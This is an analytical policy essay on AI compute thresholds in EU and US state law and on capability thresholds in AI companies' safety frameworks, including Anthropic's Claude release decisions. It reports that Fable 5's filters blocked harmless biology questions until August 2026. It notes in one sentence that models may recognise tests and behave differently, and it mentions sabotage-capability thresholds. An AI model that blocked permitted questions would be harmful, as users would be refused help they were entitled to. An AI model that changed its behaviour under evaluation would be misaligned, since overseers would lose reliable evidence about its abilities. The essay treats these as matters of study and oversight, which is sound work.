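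Revenue shows whether a company can afford to comply, but it is a poor guide to how dangerous its model is. Suppose a start-up with no revenue spends $150 million of investors' money training a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. The original RAISE Act would have treated the start-up as a large developer because it spent more than $100 million on training. Under the amended law, the start-up has only the lighter duties, although its model may be as capable as one from a company with billions in revenue.

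New York's counting rule is also shorter than the European one. It includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or "other material modifications", but does not mention synthetic data. If every total in the earlier example were ten times as large, the European method would give 1.01 × 10^26 operations, but a narrow reading of the New York text would give 8.1 × 10^25, below the state's threshold. The law creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write detailed rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The office could settle whether synthetic data counts before many developers have a reason to exploit the ambiguity.

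### Pressure to change the laws

In July 2026 the EU adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, a package of amendments meant to simplify the AI Act. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those built into regulated products, to December 2027 and August 2028. The official text of Article 51 is unchanged, so the threshold is still 10^25 floating-point operations.

The Commission can change the threshold without a new law by adopting a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025) reports that France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who has no such commercial interest, also supported a revision. An internal Commission note listed a review of the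 threshold among the priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reports that in April the Commission had still not committed to a change, although observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months. The Commission does not appear to have set a new threshold by December.

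Whether to raise the threshold depends on its purpose. The Act compares each model with the most advanced ones, which now take far more compute to train than they did in 2023, when negotiators chose the number. If training compute has continued to grow fourfold a year, a threshold that kept pace with the leading models would now be around 6 × 10^26. A new model just above 10^25 is probably well behind the leading models, so its provider has a good case for an exemption.

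But developers also get more out of each operation than they used to. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research suggesting that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, a model trained with 10^25 operations in late 2026 would be about as capable as one trained with 1.6 × 10^26 in late 2023. This is an argument for keeping the threshold or even lowering it, if the concern is what a model can do rather than how it compares with others. Article 51 mentions algorithmic improvements as a reason to change the threshold but does not specify whether to raise or lower it.

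The main threat to the state laws is federal pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and Hochul signed the New York amendments three months later. As of December 2026, Congress does not appear to have passed a law overriding either state's rules. Under the RAISE Act, the new office may let developers meet the incident-reporting duty by following equivalent federal rules.

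### How these laws differ from the cluster munition ban

The Convention on Cluster Munitions starts with a ban and excludes a weapon only if it meets all five conditions. The AI laws instead leave a model free of the added duties until its training compute passes one threshold, so a developer that wants to avoid those duties only has to keep compute below that threshold.

The heavier duties in California and New York apply only to companies above both a compute and a revenue threshold, so a company can avoid them by staying below either one, much as Nvidia avoided the American export limits of 2022. A developer is unlikely to give up revenue to avoid publishing a safety framework, but it could much more easily adjust the size of a training run.

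The treaty and the compute thresholds also have different consequences. A weapon that fails one of the treaty's conditions is illegal for every state party, while a model that passes a compute threshold can still be sold, but its developer has to do more testing and reporting. Most AI developers therefore have less reason than weapons makers to redesign a product. A company that wants to use 5 × 10^25 operations would have to give up four-fifths of them to stay below the European threshold, which is a large sacrifice to avoid some tests and reports. But the developer in the earlier example, at 1.01 × 10^25, could get below it by cutting about 1 percent of its compute, with almost no effect on what the model can do. Any deliberate avoidance is therefore most likely among developers whose plans were already close to the threshold.

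European law also lets the Commission respond to a model just below the threshold, either by designating it because of its capabilities or by lowering the threshold for everyone. The Convention has no comparable procedure short of an amendment. The New York law is closer to the Convention. Its new office can recommend changes in annual reports from 2028, but the law's definition of a frontier model makes no exception for a dangerous model below 10^26 operations. A company that has used 9.9 × 10^25 operations, by a count the state accepts, can therefore be sure that the law does not cover its model, however capable it turns out to be.

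## Whether AI developers build models to stay under the compute thresholds

A developer that uses less compute in training to stay below a threshold normally gets a weaker model, unless it can recover the lost capability another way. Pistillo and Villalobos describe four techniques that might allow this: fine-tuning, reusing one model to train another, expanding a small model into a larger one, and using much more compute when the model answers. Developers have commercial reasons to use all four, so using one doesn't show that a threshold influenced the design.

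### Four ways to save training compute

| Technique | Why developers use it anyway | Counted in the EU? | Counted in New York? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | To adapt a finished model to instructions or a special task | Yes | Yes |
| Distillation and other reuse | To get a small model that is cheap to run | Partly: private training data from the teacher model counts, but the teacher's own training does not | The law does not mention it |
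| Model expansion | To train a large model faster | Yes, including the small model's training | Probably, as a "material modification" |
| Heavy inference compute | To get better answers without training a new model | No, unless it produces training data | The law does not mention it |

Fine-tuning is further training on selected data after pre-training. It has usually taken less than 1 percent as much compute as pre-training, and it mostly brings out abilities that a model already has. A developer could try to evade a threshold by stopping the main run below it, continuing to train on general data and calling the rest fine-tuning. European and New York law count that later training toward their thresholds, so this no longer works for a company that does all the training itself.

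Pistillo and Villalobos proposed counting fine-tuning only when it exceeded 15 percent of the original training compute, partly because developers also use it to make models safer. If all fine-tuning counted, a developer that finished pre-training at 9.95 × 10^24 operations could add only about 0.5 percent more before passing the European threshold, which would give it a reason to skimp on safety training. Heim and Koessler wanted to leave fine-tuning out entirely because it used so little compute, but that advice is now outdated. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that in about September 2024 developers began using far more compute after pre-training, to teach models to reason step by step. It cites an estimate that this compute could grow tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would grow from 1 percent of pre-training compute to 100 percent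 in eight months, although Epoch AI doubts that such growth can last much longer than a year.

In distillation, a small "student" model learns from the answers of a larger "teacher". Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this and similar methods can cut training compute by up to a factor of ten. That figure is probably too high as a general rule, because it rests largely on how much smaller students are than their teachers, and students are not always as capable. In an experiment they cite, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60 percent less compute, a factor of 2.5. At that rate, a student trained with just under 10^25 operations would match an ordinary model trained with 2.5 × 10^25.

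They also describe a developer that trains a teacher above the threshold, never releases it, and sells only the student. But Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns that the AI Act may cover models that a company keeps in-house. The law firm Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* adds that the Act allows other ways of identifying a highly capable model, including test results, so the student might be covered too. In New York and California, training the teacher with more than 10^26 operations is enough to make the company a frontier developer.

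Model expansion starts from a small trained model and adds new, untrained parameters. The larger model then learns faster than one trained from scratch. Reported compute savings range from 20 to 76 percent. If expansion saved half, a model that would otherwise take 1.6 × 10^25 operations would take 8 × 10^24, which is below the European threshold even with the small model's training included. But many of the experiments used models far smaller than those near the threshold, and Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that most researchers did not design their experiments to measure these savings.

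### Moving compute from training to answering

Current thresholds handle heavy inference compute worse than any other technique, because it needs no extra training. A model can write a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or produce many answers and pick the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual inference compute can replace about a 100-fold increase in training compute. The gains usually level off after that, except in mathematics and programming, where up to a million times the usual inference compute can replace a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in training compute.

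This takes a lot of computation for a popular product. By their figures, a model that took 10^24 operations to train normally uses about 10^11 operations per token. Suppose its developer raises that to 10^14 to match a model that took 10^26 operations to train and uses 10^12 per token. Compared with the larger model, this saves 9.9 × 10^25 operations in training but uses an extra 9.9 × 10^13 for every token of the answer. The extra operations cancel out the saving after a trillion tokens. A service that gave 100 million people 1,000 tokens a day would generate that many in ten days.

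The cost is a much smaller obstacle for someone with a few valuable questions, including someone planning an attack, and it is falling. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) regards this as a threat to the whole approach of regulating by training compute, but adds that a GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times the usual inference compute might be unable to use most of it, because getting past each plateau takes substantial research. Inference compute would also be difficult to count, since the total would depend on how each customer used the model. *Beyond Training* therefore proposes keeping training thresholds as a first screen and adding separate controls on models in use.

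### The dispute over whether avoidance works

In August 2024, Heim and Koessler wrote that one of the main advantages of using training compute for thresholds is that it is hard to circumvent. A developer might lower a model's score on a particular test without making the model much less capable, but training it with less compute and the same methods does make it less capable. They accepted that better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability, but called this natural progress rather than active circumvention. They also doubted that improvements after pre-training would let a model match one pre-trained with orders of magnitude more compute.

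Sara Hooker, who headed a research group at the AI company Cohere, had argued the opposite a month earlier in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She called the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". On a public leaderboard, the best score for models with up to 13 billion parameters had risen from about 39 to 77 percent in two years. Aya 23, a Cohere model with 8 billion parameters, outperformed an older model with 176 billion.

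These comparisons are weaker evidence than they seem, because parameter count alone doesn't determine training compute. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens takes as many operations to train as an 80-billion-parameter model trained on 1.5 trillion. But better data and methods accounted for much of the progress, and over time they let developers reach a given capability with less compute.

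Hooker also found an easier way around the lower threshold for biological models in the 2023 American executive order. A developer could keep biological data just below half of the training data, and only the general threshold, a thousand times higher, would apply. The developer would not have to cut compute, and the model's biological abilities might hardly change. The order is no longer in force, so the example now matters mainly to people drafting similar rules.

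Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) warned that developers might "game compute thresholds rather than meaningfully address risks", but gave no example of a company doing so. The paper relied heavily on Hooker's essay, so it is not independent support. Cohere was also a developer that such rules might cover.

In the spring of 2024, Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, made a different argument in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*. Some American banking rules depend on a bank's size, but banks generally want to grow. AI developers, by contrast, already try to use less compute because it costs money, so Ball concluded that a threshold adds one more incentive to a strong existing trend.

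One consequence of Ball's argument favours Heim and Koessler. If developers already use every efficient method they know, a developer that cuts its training compute because of a law has no unused methods to make up the difference and must accept a weaker model. The exceptions are methods whose compute the law doesn't count, such as heavy use of inference compute and learning from a teacher model. A developer might use these more than it otherwise would, because the law makes them more attractive relative to training that counts.

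Heim and Koessler are therefore right about a developer with fixed methods, and Hooker is right that a fixed threshold captures less of what matters as methods improve. The two claims also concern different kinds of capability. A developer below the threshold may stay behind rivals who apply the same improvements to larger models, but its model may still be capable enough to be dangerous.

Most of these texts appeared before September 2024, when OpenAI introduced o1, a model that reasons at length before answering. Developments since then support Hooker's side more. Epoch AI estimates that reasoning methods let developers cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold without losing performance, though it warns that the figure rests on limited data and varies by test. Heim and Koessler had suggested setting thresholds about ten times lower to allow for improvements of this kind, and reasoning methods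 alone would use up that margin.

In October 2024, Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defended thresholds partly by arguing that the most advanced language models had always been those with the most training compute. GPT-5 has since become an exception. The article's main argument has held up better. Testing every new model for dangerous abilities would be very costly for small companies, so regulators need a cheap way to choose which models to test. The article also accepted that models like o1 were a problem for thresholds, and suggested covering smaller models with similar capabilities.

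The European Commission's 2025 guidelines settled many of the questions about how to count operations, so Hooker's complaint that nobody had defined this is now partly out of date.

### How much capability a developer gives up

A scaling law gives a rough idea of what it would cost a developer to get below the European threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos take an exponent of 0.15 from a 2022 study of language models known as Chinchilla:

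loss after the cut ÷ loss before the cut = (compute before ÷ compute after)^0.15

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. If a developer trims a planned training run from 1.2 × 10^25 operations to just under 10^25, the loss rises by a factor of 1.2^0.15, or about 1.028. A tenfold cut, from 10^26, raises it by a factor of 10^0.15, or about 1.41.

| Planned operations | Cut needed to reach 10^25 | Increase in loss | Time for better algorithms to make up for it |
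|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 × 10^25 | 1% | 0.15% | 4 days |
| 1.2 × 10^25 | 17% | 2.8% | 2.4 months |
| 2 × 10^25 | 50% | 11% | 9 months |
| 5 × 10^25 | 80% | 27% | 21 months |
| 10^26 | 90% | 41% | 2.5 years |
| 10^27 | 99% | 100% | 5 years |

(The last column assumes that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months, the estimate given earlier.)

Pistillo and Villalobos treat a 2 percent change in loss as the smallest that a developer could reliably detect. By that standard, a developer could trim any run of up to 1.14 × 10^25 operations to below the threshold without a measurable effect, and at 1.2 × 10^25 the effect is barely measurable. Heim and Koessler are right that a model gets worse when its developer trains it less, but near the threshold the difference is too small to make the model noticeably safer.

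The argument is much stronger for runs planned well above the threshold. A developer that cut a planned run from 10^26 operations to 10^25 would lose the equivalent of about two and a half years of efficiency gains, while its competitors used the same improved algorithms on larger runs. Heim and Koessler (2024) estimate that 10^25 operations cost about $7 million. Cutting the run of 1.2 × 10^25 to 10^25 would therefore save roughly $1.4 million, plus the cost of complying with the law. The tenfold cut would save $63 million, but few companies that could afford the larger run would want the resulting model.

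These figures are only illustrative. The formula fits best if a developer scales the model and its data together, and it describes only the part of the loss that training can remove. Some text is unpredictable however good the model is, so the total loss would rise by less than the table shows. A small change in loss can also come with a larger change in a particular ability. But the contrast between a small cut in compute and a tenfold cut doesn't depend on the exact exponent.

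If developers were avoiding the threshold, one would therefore expect unusually few models just above 10^25, perhaps up to twice that figure, and unusually many just below it. Models planned at ten times the threshold should be largely unaffected.

### Models near the European threshold

Epoch AI's list, which runs to about mid-2025, includes six models at 1.0 to 1.2 × 10^25 operations. If developers were avoiding the threshold, there would be a gap in that range. The table also includes three well-documented models from just below the threshold.

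| Model | Training operations | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 6.3 × 10^24 | Known training details |
| Apertus | 6.7 × 10^24 | Developers' report |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | Known training details |
| Inflection-2 | 1.0 × 10^25 | Developer's announcement |
| Inflection-2.5 | 1.0 × 10^25 | Epoch AI's judgement |
| Aramco Metabrain | 1.1 × 10^25 | Size of model and data, low precision |
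| Mistral Large | 1.1 × 10^25 | Cost of training, low precision |
| Pangu Ultra | 1.1 × 10^25 | Size of model and data |
| GLM-4 | 1.2 × 10^25 | Size of model and data |

The models in the table don't obviously cluster just below the threshold, and there is no clear gap above it. Mistral is a useful case because it is a French company and cannot easily avoid European law by staying out of the market. Epoch AI estimates that Mistral followed Mistral Large with a model that took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train, so the company doesn't seem to have treated the threshold as a limit.

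But the list is a poor basis for the bunching test. Epoch AI was looking for models above 10^25 operations, so it had less reason to document those just below. A complete count might show bunching just below the threshold that doesn't appear in this table. The 22 models that Epoch AI could not confidently place below the threshold could also change the result.

The estimates can be too rough to show which side of the threshold a model is on. Inflection said it used 40 percent of GPT-4's compute to train Inflection-2.5. Based on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, that would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI recorded 1.0 × 10^25 instead, because the model outperformed Inflection-2, which had used that much. The change is reasonable, but it moved the model from below the threshold to exactly on it.

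The errors are larger for models whose compute Epoch AI had to infer from test scores. They average a factor of 2.2, with a 90 percent range of 1.1 to 5. A model that took 9 × 10^24 operations could easily have an estimate from 4 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^25. With such data, an investigator would have little chance of detecting a concentration of models in the last 10 or 20 percent below the threshold.

The list's timing is an even bigger problem, because Epoch AI compiled it before the European duties began in August 2025. Stan reports that the Commission's power to impose fines began only a year after that. Developers knew about the threshold from late 2023 and may have planned ahead, but they had much less reason to stay under it than they do now. The list is therefore most useful as a record of what developers built before the rule took full effect. An investigator could compare it with models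 from 2026 and later, if their developers published enough information.

### Leading models and the American threshold

The evidence about the most advanced models is better, because they are so far above the European threshold that rough estimates are enough to show they exceed it. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, as the first model in its data above 10^26 operations. Epoch AI's list puts Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26. The paper's central forecast was about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* gives a median forecast of 81 by the end of 2028.

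By late 2026 the leading models were much larger. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said in November that they were trained with roughly 10^27 operations, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. His round figure is not a measurement, and he gave it while arguing against a proposed threshold of 10^25, but it is close to what earlier growth rates would predict. If it is even roughly right, leading developers are training models with about ten times the compute that triggers duties in California and a hundred times the European threshold, so they are not keeping their largest models below either one.

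The period before that might look like avoidance. Epoch AI notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute. Epoch AI puts GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10^25, so these models used less than about 6 × 10^25, a figure above the European threshold but below the American one.

However, the American order required only reports, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's governor did not sign the state's law until that September. A developer that kept a model below the threshold in the meantime would have been avoiding a rule that did not exist, though it may have expected one.

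Even in this group, some models are hard to place above or below the American threshold. Epoch AI's list gives 6.4 × 10^25 operations for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which is below it. But the blogger tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, gives GPT-4.5 ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute, which would be about 2.1 × 10^26, well above the threshold. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26, with a likely range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26.

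### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

GPT-5 is the most prominent case of a developer reducing its training compute. Each earlier GPT model had used more than the one before, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations to continue the pattern. Epoch AI estimates that it used less than GPT-4.5, although the exact figures are uncertain. The estimate covers only the final training run, and OpenAI probably used more compute on the whole project, including experiments.

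Epoch AI's explanation is commercial. OpenAI could improve a model more cheaply by teaching it to reason after pre-training than by making it larger. In Epoch AI's illustration, $20 million of pre-training with the new methods achieves the same performance as $200 million without them. OpenAI could have applied the same methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more time, experiments and data. OpenAI was under pressure to release something because Anthropic's models had been outperforming OpenAI's at programming.

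Other evidence fits this account. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believed OpenAI saw it as "a big disaster" that GPT-4.5 was worse at programming than a smaller Anthropic model. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* lists the model's prices per token as 10 to 15 times those of GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model. tmychow found that GPT-4.5 did about as well as its size would predict, or better, based on the results of eight Llama 3 models. So training a larger model still helped, but developers had found cheaper ways to get a similar improvement.

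None of these sources mentions regulation as a reason. They are outsiders' reconstructions, and OpenAI might have had reasons it did not share. But the legal incentive was weak. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, no American compute threshold was in force. The European threshold was in force, but the cut doesn't appear to have been large enough to bring GPT-5 below it. At Heim and Koessler's price, the $20 million in Epoch AI's illustration would buy almost 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly three times the European threshold.

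GPT-5 shows that a developer can reduce training compute and still produce a better model. OpenAI did this by changing its methods, so the result does not contradict Heim and Koessler's argument, which is about fixed methods. But it weakens any assumption that a model trained with less compute is safer. If OpenAI could do this for commercial reasons, a developer nearer to a threshold could do it to stay below the threshold, and outsiders could not tell which reason applied.

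### Commercial savings or deliberate avoidance

No developer appears to have said publicly that it sized a model to stay below a compute threshold. The closest are developers that calculated their total compute and reported that it was below the threshold, as the *Thomson* team did. Nvidia openly said that it designed its chips for China to comply, but a chipmaker needs to assure customers that its products are legal to buy. An AI developer gains little from announcing that it trained less to avoid safety duties, so the lack of such statements is only weak evidence that nobody has done it.

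A developer may also find it easier to report a lower compute figure than to redesign its model. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the compute rules in Europe and the United States have relied on figures developers report themselves, with no independent technical check. A company slightly above 10^25 could choose a favourable way of counting or underreport its compute. According to the defence of thresholds in Transformer, outright lying is unlikely for a model that costs hundreds of millions of dollars, because the company would have a good chance of being caught. That is less reassuring for a model near the European threshold, which costs a small fraction of that amount and whose compute estimate can be off by 30 percent if it was made in good faith.

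The evidence suggests that the leading developers reduced training compute for commercial efficiency, not to stay under the thresholds. They did so when other methods gave better returns, and later built models far above every threshold. There is too little data to tell whether the same is true of developers whose plans fall between about 10^25 and 2 × 10^25 operations. These developers have the most to gain from a small cut in compute, their models attract less attention, and the European rule has been enforceable for only four months. Deliberate avoidance is plausible in this group, but nobody has documented a case.

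A change in the European threshold would be a much better test. If the Commission raised it to 10^26, developers that had been stopping just short of 10^25 would no longer have a legal reason to do so. Any cluster of models below the old threshold should then disappear, as the excess of heavy cars in Japan did when the government moved the weight steps. If models still clustered there, their developers' budgets would be a more likely explanation than the law. The test would work only if developers published their training compute, even for models below the new threshold.

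## Capability thresholds in AI companies' safety frameworks

A developer with better methods can train a more dangerous model with less compute. Several AI companies have therefore promised to add safeguards based on what a model can do, in documents usually called safety frameworks. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compared these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The comparison defines a capability threshold as a level of ability that would pose severe risk and require strong new safeguards. METR found that 12 companies' frameworks cover accountability and updates, but only eight set conditions for halting development. Seven deal with elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability in a test.

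### What three companies have promised

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. The lower one, CB-1, covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background produce and use a known type of weapon. The higher one, CB-2, covers models that could "functionally substitute" for the rare specialists needed to develop a new weapon with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. The other two thresholds concern AI systems in a position to carry out serious sabotage and models that automate AI research.

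OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, whose latest version appears to date from April 2025, sets two levels, High and Critical, for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) uses Critical Capability Levels.

| | Evidence | Who decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Tests, trials with experts, and a written risk assessment every three to six months | The chief executive and a designated member of staff, the Responsible Scaling Officer | CB-1: filters on dangerous requests, vetting of exempted users, and security against theft. CB-2: the same protections for more kinds of use, and advice to policymakers |
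| OpenAI | Tests and expert assessments | Company leaders, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group | High: no release until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. Critical: safeguards during development too |
| Google DeepMind | Early-warning tests, then a broader assessment | The company | Safety and security measures, some of them before a model reaches the level |

All three companies have reworded their thresholds since the start of 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI now tracks an ability only if the danger it poses meets five criteria, such as being plausible, measurable and severe. All five must be met, like the conditions in the cluster munition ban, but the effect is the opposite because an ability that fails one of them stays outside the thresholds.

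Google DeepMind (2025) narrowed its definitions in September 2025 to focus on the most critical threats. In April 2026 it added a second type of threshold, Tracked Capability Levels, in some fields. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, describes the new levels as an improvement but finds that the framework still depends on internal judgement, with little outside accountability.

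Anthropic has also changed what happens when a model crosses a threshold. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's first policy, from 2023, committed it to pause development if it could not adopt adequate safeguards in time. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, which it says it cannot promise to follow alone. For CB-2, it recommends security that would stop even well-resourced attackers, but its own plan mostly extends existing protections. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development. The change gives the company less reason to keep a model below CB-2, but also means that crossing the threshold adds less protection.

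### Judging an ability

Inspectors should agree on the number of submunitions in a shell, but two biologists who watch the same trial may disagree about whether a model "significantly helps" someone. A successful test shows that a model has an ability, but an unsuccessful one may show only that the testers did not draw it out. Weapons tests can also be misleading, as the M85's results in Lebanon showed, but clearance teams could check those tests by counting the duds on the ground.

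The developer usually writes the test, runs it and judges the result. In 2024 Anthropic stopped committing to particular tests in advance, because fixed tests might miss new dangers or trigger safeguards too early. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in February that ruling out that a model had reached its threshold for AI research required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Without a fixed test, a developer has no exact score to design a model around, but it has more room to interpret an awkward result in its own favour.

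Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently, a limitation that Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists.

### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force in May 2025 allowed the company to release a model with its ordinary safeguards only if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. A model that might have crossed a threshold needed the stronger AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards. This put the burden of proof on the developer, much as the Convention puts it on anyone who wants to keep a weapon.

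Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 reports ten kinds of test on biological risks. In some, people attempted parts of the planning for a biological attack with the model's help. In others, experts probed the model for dangerous advice, or the model answered questions about virology and laboratory work. Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, and it released the model with the ASL-3 safeguards.

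The company accepted the burden of the safeguards, although it could have cited the same uncertainty as a reason to wait for better evidence. Its decision is good evidence that a voluntary threshold can change what a company does. OpenAI reasoned similarly in 2026, when it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities, after rating earlier models High.

But Anthropic had also made the ASL-3 standard slightly easier to meet. On 14 May, about a week before the release, it dropped the requirement to protect the model against theft by sophisticated insiders. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that the main danger was many people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen because someone found a way around the filters than because someone stole the model. That argument is reasonable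 but incomplete, because a thief could also publish a stolen model for anyone to use.

### Claude Mythos 5.2, November 2026

Anthropic now releases its strongest model in two forms, Fable and Mythos. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that both are the same underlying model. Fable is available to everyone and has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while Mythos is for organisations that Anthropic has vetted. The threshold describes what the underlying model could do for an attacker, so adding filters to Fable does not move the model below it. The European Commission treats safeguards the same way under the AI Act.

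Anthropic treats these models as having reached CB-1, so the open question is whether they have reached CB-2. In June 2026, it judged that Mythos 5 had not, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. In September, it reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty", according to its *System Card* (2026). In November, it judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either.

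*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the model's system card, quotes the main evidence from a trial with experts. Participants had 16 hours to produce a research report with the model's help. One scenario concerned bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other rare earths.

| Finding | Bearing on CB-2 |
|---|---|
| 13 of 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of 16 in the other said they could not have finished in time without the model | Suggests the threshold is closer |
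| Graders thought the reports would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5 | Suggests the threshold is closer |
| No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility | Suggests the model falls short |
| The model misjudged which ideas were new and which technical details mattered | Suggests the model falls short |

Sixteen hours is two working days, so by the graders' estimate the model made the teams about seven and a half times as fast. The CB-2 threshold, however, concerns whether a model can replace a leading specialist, not how much it speeds up work. Such a specialist would be expected to notice that a plan was impractical. Anthropic found that the model was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data but showed "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". This supports the company's conclusion under the threshold's wording.

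The evidence could err in either direction. Participants' opinions about what they could have done alone are weaker evidence than a comparison with teams that worked without the model. The teams also had trouble with the software around the model, which may have lowered their scores. An attacker with more than 16 hours might also be able to fix an impractical plan.

Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably did not cross CB-2, but he has reservations about the method. Anthropic gathers a lot of data, sees that the numbers have risen moderately, and then decides whether they are high enough, but it has not explained how high they would have had to be to trigger the threshold. He expects that someone will eventually find a way around the models' remaining weaknesses, and he is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance".

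The first part of this criticism is hard to answer. If reports had scored 5 out of 10 for feasibility, outsiders could not have told whether Anthropic should have reached a different decision. The second part is a forecast, but the trial gives it some support. Teams worked much faster with the later of two models released a few months apart, while judgement remained the barrier. If the next model improved as quickly in judgement, a series of small steps since the last assessment would be a poor guide to its abilities.

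An outside group reviewed the earlier decision on Mythos 5.1 and also agreed with it. But *Review of the CB risk determination* objects that the conclusion may have depended on fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed chemical weapons. It also criticises Anthropic for not asking outsiders to check this part of the assessment before release, although it had done so for risks from autonomous AI.

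Anthropic treated uncertainty differently in its 2025 and 2026 decisions. Under the 2025 rule, it would have had to show that Mythos 5.2 was sufficiently far below CB-2, which would have been difficult because of a series of increasingly uncertain judgements. Version 3.4 of the policy has no such rule, so a model can be close to a threshold and still count as below it.

This matters less in practice because Anthropic also adds protections below the threshold. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* points out that it did so for Mythos 5 and proposes formal warning levels between CB-1 and CB-2. Without such levels, Anthropic can adjust these protections as it likes. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company cut the number of biology requests Fable 5 blocked by about 85 percent. The company wanted to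 stop blocking harmless questions, and the filters still covered fields such as virology and toxicology.

### A threshold rewritten before a release

A company can also end up below a threshold by changing it. Anthropic reworded CB-2 on 26 May 2026, and its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced the new models on 9 June.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (April 2026) covered models that could "significantly help" attackers, such as a moderately resourced team with expert support. The new wording sets a higher bar by requiring a model to substitute for rare specialists. But it also makes the threshold easier to cross in one respect, because it includes weapons with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19, while the April wording applied only to weapons that could do damage "far beyond" that.

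The decision would have been harder to defend under the April wording. Anthropic wrote in the June system card that without safeguards Mythos 5 could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", which is very close to the April description of the help a model would have to give. This does not prove that Mythos 5 would have crossed the April threshold, because the system card's summary does not include how destructive the resulting weapons might be.

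Anthropic's stated reason for the change was to "better track the threat model of concern". That is defensible, because almost any capable research tool helps experts significantly, so the old wording might have covered models that added little to the danger. Given the dates, Anthropic may have redrawn the threshold to fit a coming model, or it may have noticed the flaw when it tried to apply the old wording to a real one. No public evidence settles which explanation is right. Anthropic published both versions, so outsiders can compare them.

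### The dispute over AI research

Anthropic has reworded its threshold for automated AI research even more often. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress speeds up dramatically for reasons that probably include automation. The policy defines a dramatic speedup as two years' normal progress in one year. If compute and algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, their combined gain is 3 × 3, or ninefold. Two years' progress would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

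Under the policy in April 2026, Anthropic was to compare that rate with the rate it would expect if AI contributed little to the research. In July the company added a second comparison, with the fastest rate it had seen over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much.

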